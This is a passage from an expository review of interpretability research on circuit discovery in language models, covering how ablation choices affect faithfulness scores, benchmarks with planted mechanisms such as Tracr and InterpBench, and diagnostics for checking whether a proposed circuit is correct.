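Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis, with single connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

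Averaging the logit differences before taking their ratio gave a much lower score than computing a ratio for each prompt and averaging the ratios. The ratios also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect of the second choice in newer models. For each model, the researchers took the connections that ACDC had selected for all five kinds of prompt. They tested this core first with only those connections intact, then with every outgoing connection of the same components intact. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, enough to make a circuit that barely worked on its own look almost perfect.

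In Miller and colleagues' experiment, the more selective test gave the higher score, probably because extra connections can help or hurt. In the copying task, the extra connections supplied routes that the core lacked, but in the Mary-and-John circuit they may have carried signals that favoured the wrong name.

The test should match the claim. A test of whether certain neurons matter can keep all of their connections, but a test of whether they work through particular connections should keep only those connections intact.

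### When the score favours a worse circuit

The ranking of circuits would still be useful if every circuit's score rose or fell by the same amount. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ranking holds by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits on two measures. The first was faithfulness, or how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. The second was behaviour on 100 new prompts, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. The behaviour test always used resampling. A pair was misranked if the circuit with worse behaviour had higher faithfulness.

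They first made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones, so that a search algorithm couldn't have caused any misranking. They then compared circuits found by four discovery methods on four language tasks, including the Mary-and-John task. EAP is attribution patching for connections, EAP-IG is its integrated-gradients version, and Edge-SP learns a mask over connections. The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked and, in parentheses, how many percentage points worse the higher-ranked circuit was on average in those pairs.

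| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Faithfulness with zeros was not much better than chance, which would misrank about half of the pairs. Edge-SP's loss of 11.75 points is the largest in the table, and most of the others are below 3 points.

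The resampling column is the fairest test of faithfulness because both measures use the same kind of replacement. The losses in this column are equivalent to one or two prompts in a hundred. Some of the reversals may be due to sampling noise, and others to the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. The mean and zero columns compare one ablation method with another, so they show that the methods disagree but don't prove that resampling is right.

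In the experiment with edited circuits, choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness sometimes meant choosing one that was at least 5 points worse. On the four language tasks, this serious error occurred in about 0.7% of all pairs when faithfulness was measured with resampling and in about 21% when it was measured with zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still take inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs changes what the components compute. One circuit may simply be less affected by the replacements than another. This resembles what Li and Janson call spoofing, but it affects whole circuits.

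To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 of them, it was enough to restore the signals at about 5% of the places where excluded signals enter. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the errors, although the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair. The restorations do not provide a better score, because a restored signal may carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

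### Networks with a planted mechanism

These experiments test a circuit by its outputs. To check whether the circuit contains the right components, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can try their tools on models they fully understand.

Even when a model's program is known, which connections belong in the circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled model that outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Because these are the same for every input, resampling leaves the information intact and the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with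 resampling but compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, so all three of their search methods seemed to make errors. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the resampling circuit instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Compiled models are also unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two features share the same neurons through superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow known programs. The benchmark has 86 small models, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. The training combines three goals:

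1. The model must give the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. Each step of the program has a matching component in the model. When the trainers replace the result of a step with its value on another input, and do the same to the matching component, the program and the model must still give the same output.
3. Replacing any component that has no matching step must not change the output.

The third goal stops the model from computing part of its answer outside the planted circuit. In tests on 16 of these models, ACDC did clearly better than a mask over whole components, EAP-IG came close to ACDC, and EAP did poorly. Geng and colleagues found an especially large gap between EAP and EAP-IG on one InterpBench model, where circuits from EAP matched the model's answers 26% of the time on average, compared with 100% for EAP-IG.

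It is less clear whether methods that work on planted mechanisms also work on learned ones. Gupta and colleagues show that the weights of their models are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models than the weights of Tracr models are. Their models also respond more like ordinary ones when the researchers ablate the components that ACDC rejects. But each model performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

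The training also discourages backup components. If another component took over when the trainers replaced a planted one, the model's output would stay the same when the program's output should change, and the loss would rise. A method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still miss redundant neurons like a and b.

Components outside the planted circuit may also add a constant to the output, because the third goal penalizes only changes. Zero ablation removes that constant, which may explain why it sometimes gives absurd results on these models. In one model, faithfulness measured with zero ablation ranked a randomly edited circuit above the planted one in 72% of comparisons. Yet those higher-ranked edited circuits matched the model's answers, on average, 61 percentage points less often than the planted circuit did.

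Even a planted circuit may not be the only one that works. In six of the ten InterpBench models that Geng and colleagues used, EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits of the same size as the planted one, with an average agreement with the model of 100%. The circuits may differ only in connections that carry nothing useful, but their outputs can't show which one is the planted circuit.

### Which check catches which error

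Seth and colleagues designed CircuitKIT to report several diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score. Each check below catches a different error, illustrated with the four-neuron network. Unless otherwise noted in the table, all four neurons have a value of 1, and ablating a neuron sets it to 0.

| Check | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs not used in the selection | The set works only on the inputs used to choose it | With a at 0 and the rest at 1, {a, c, d} gives y = 1 instead of 2 |
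| Random sets of the same size | Almost any set that large would score well | The average faithfulness of a three-neuron set is already 3/4 |
| Several ablation methods | The replacement values do part of the work | {c, d} has a faithfulness of 1 with means but 1/2 with zeros |
| Necessity as well as sufficiency | The set leaves out redundant neurons | Removing {a, c, d} leaves y = 1 |
| Predicting interventions not yet tried | The account of how the neurons combine is wrong | The rule y = c + d fits every single ablation but predicts 0 when c and d are both gone, and y is actually 1 |

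New inputs help only if they differ from the original ones in relevant ways. Sentences from the same template can miss the same failures, so a different kind of prompt tests a circuit more rigorously. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average, which would reveal when a circuit fails on particular sentences.

As in the tests of NeurFlow, beating random sets is easy. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but randomly chosen connections rarely form an unbroken path from input to output. Comparing a good circuit with slightly edited versions of itself is a harder test. When Geng and colleagues swapped 5% of the connections in the published Mary-and-John circuit for others, its agreement with the model fell from 99% to 95% on average, and swapping 20% reduced it to 66%. These results show that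 many of the circuit's connections matter, which a comparison with random sets can't show.

Using several ablation methods doesn't always give a clear answer. In the copying study, connections selected only for one frequency range helped prompts from that range more than other prompts, by about 2 percentage points under resampling. Under zero ablation, this advantage almost disappeared, but the larger models could barely do the task. Under mean ablation, it was not statistically significant in any model, although it was larger than under resampling in three of the five. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampling, but the mean ablation results make this uncertain.

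Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the components GPT-2 uses to predict that a name comes next, and with their means if it should include only the components used to choose between the names.

Necessity tests can be too easy to pass, because removing a large circuit may break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small and tested it on seven new behaviours. Removing each circuit eliminated almost all of the behaviour, and random sets of the same size could not reproduce it. For the six behaviours with published circuits, the agent's circuits included 42 of the 44 components earlier researchers named. But each circuit had between 480 and 1,175 connections, and the whole model has only 156 attention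 heads and MLP blocks. A circuit that large can include most of the named components without identifying what distinguishes them from the others.

Predictions are most useful when they concern an intervention that wasn't used to select the neurons. If a model uses the same mechanism to copy rare and common tokens, moving the last token's activations from one prompt into another should make the model give the first prompt's answer, even if the two prompts use tokens of different frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this in the residual stream, and the prediction held at least 94% of the time in the four larger models.

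Such a test can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one. All 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found passed every intervention in their test. It therefore makes sense to look for an intervention that should have different effects under the remaining explanations. In the four-neuron network, if only a, c and d produce the output, removing a should lower y to 1. If only b, c and d do, removing a should change nothing. Removing a leaves y at 2, which rules out the first explanation. Removing b instead also leaves y at 2, which rules out the second.
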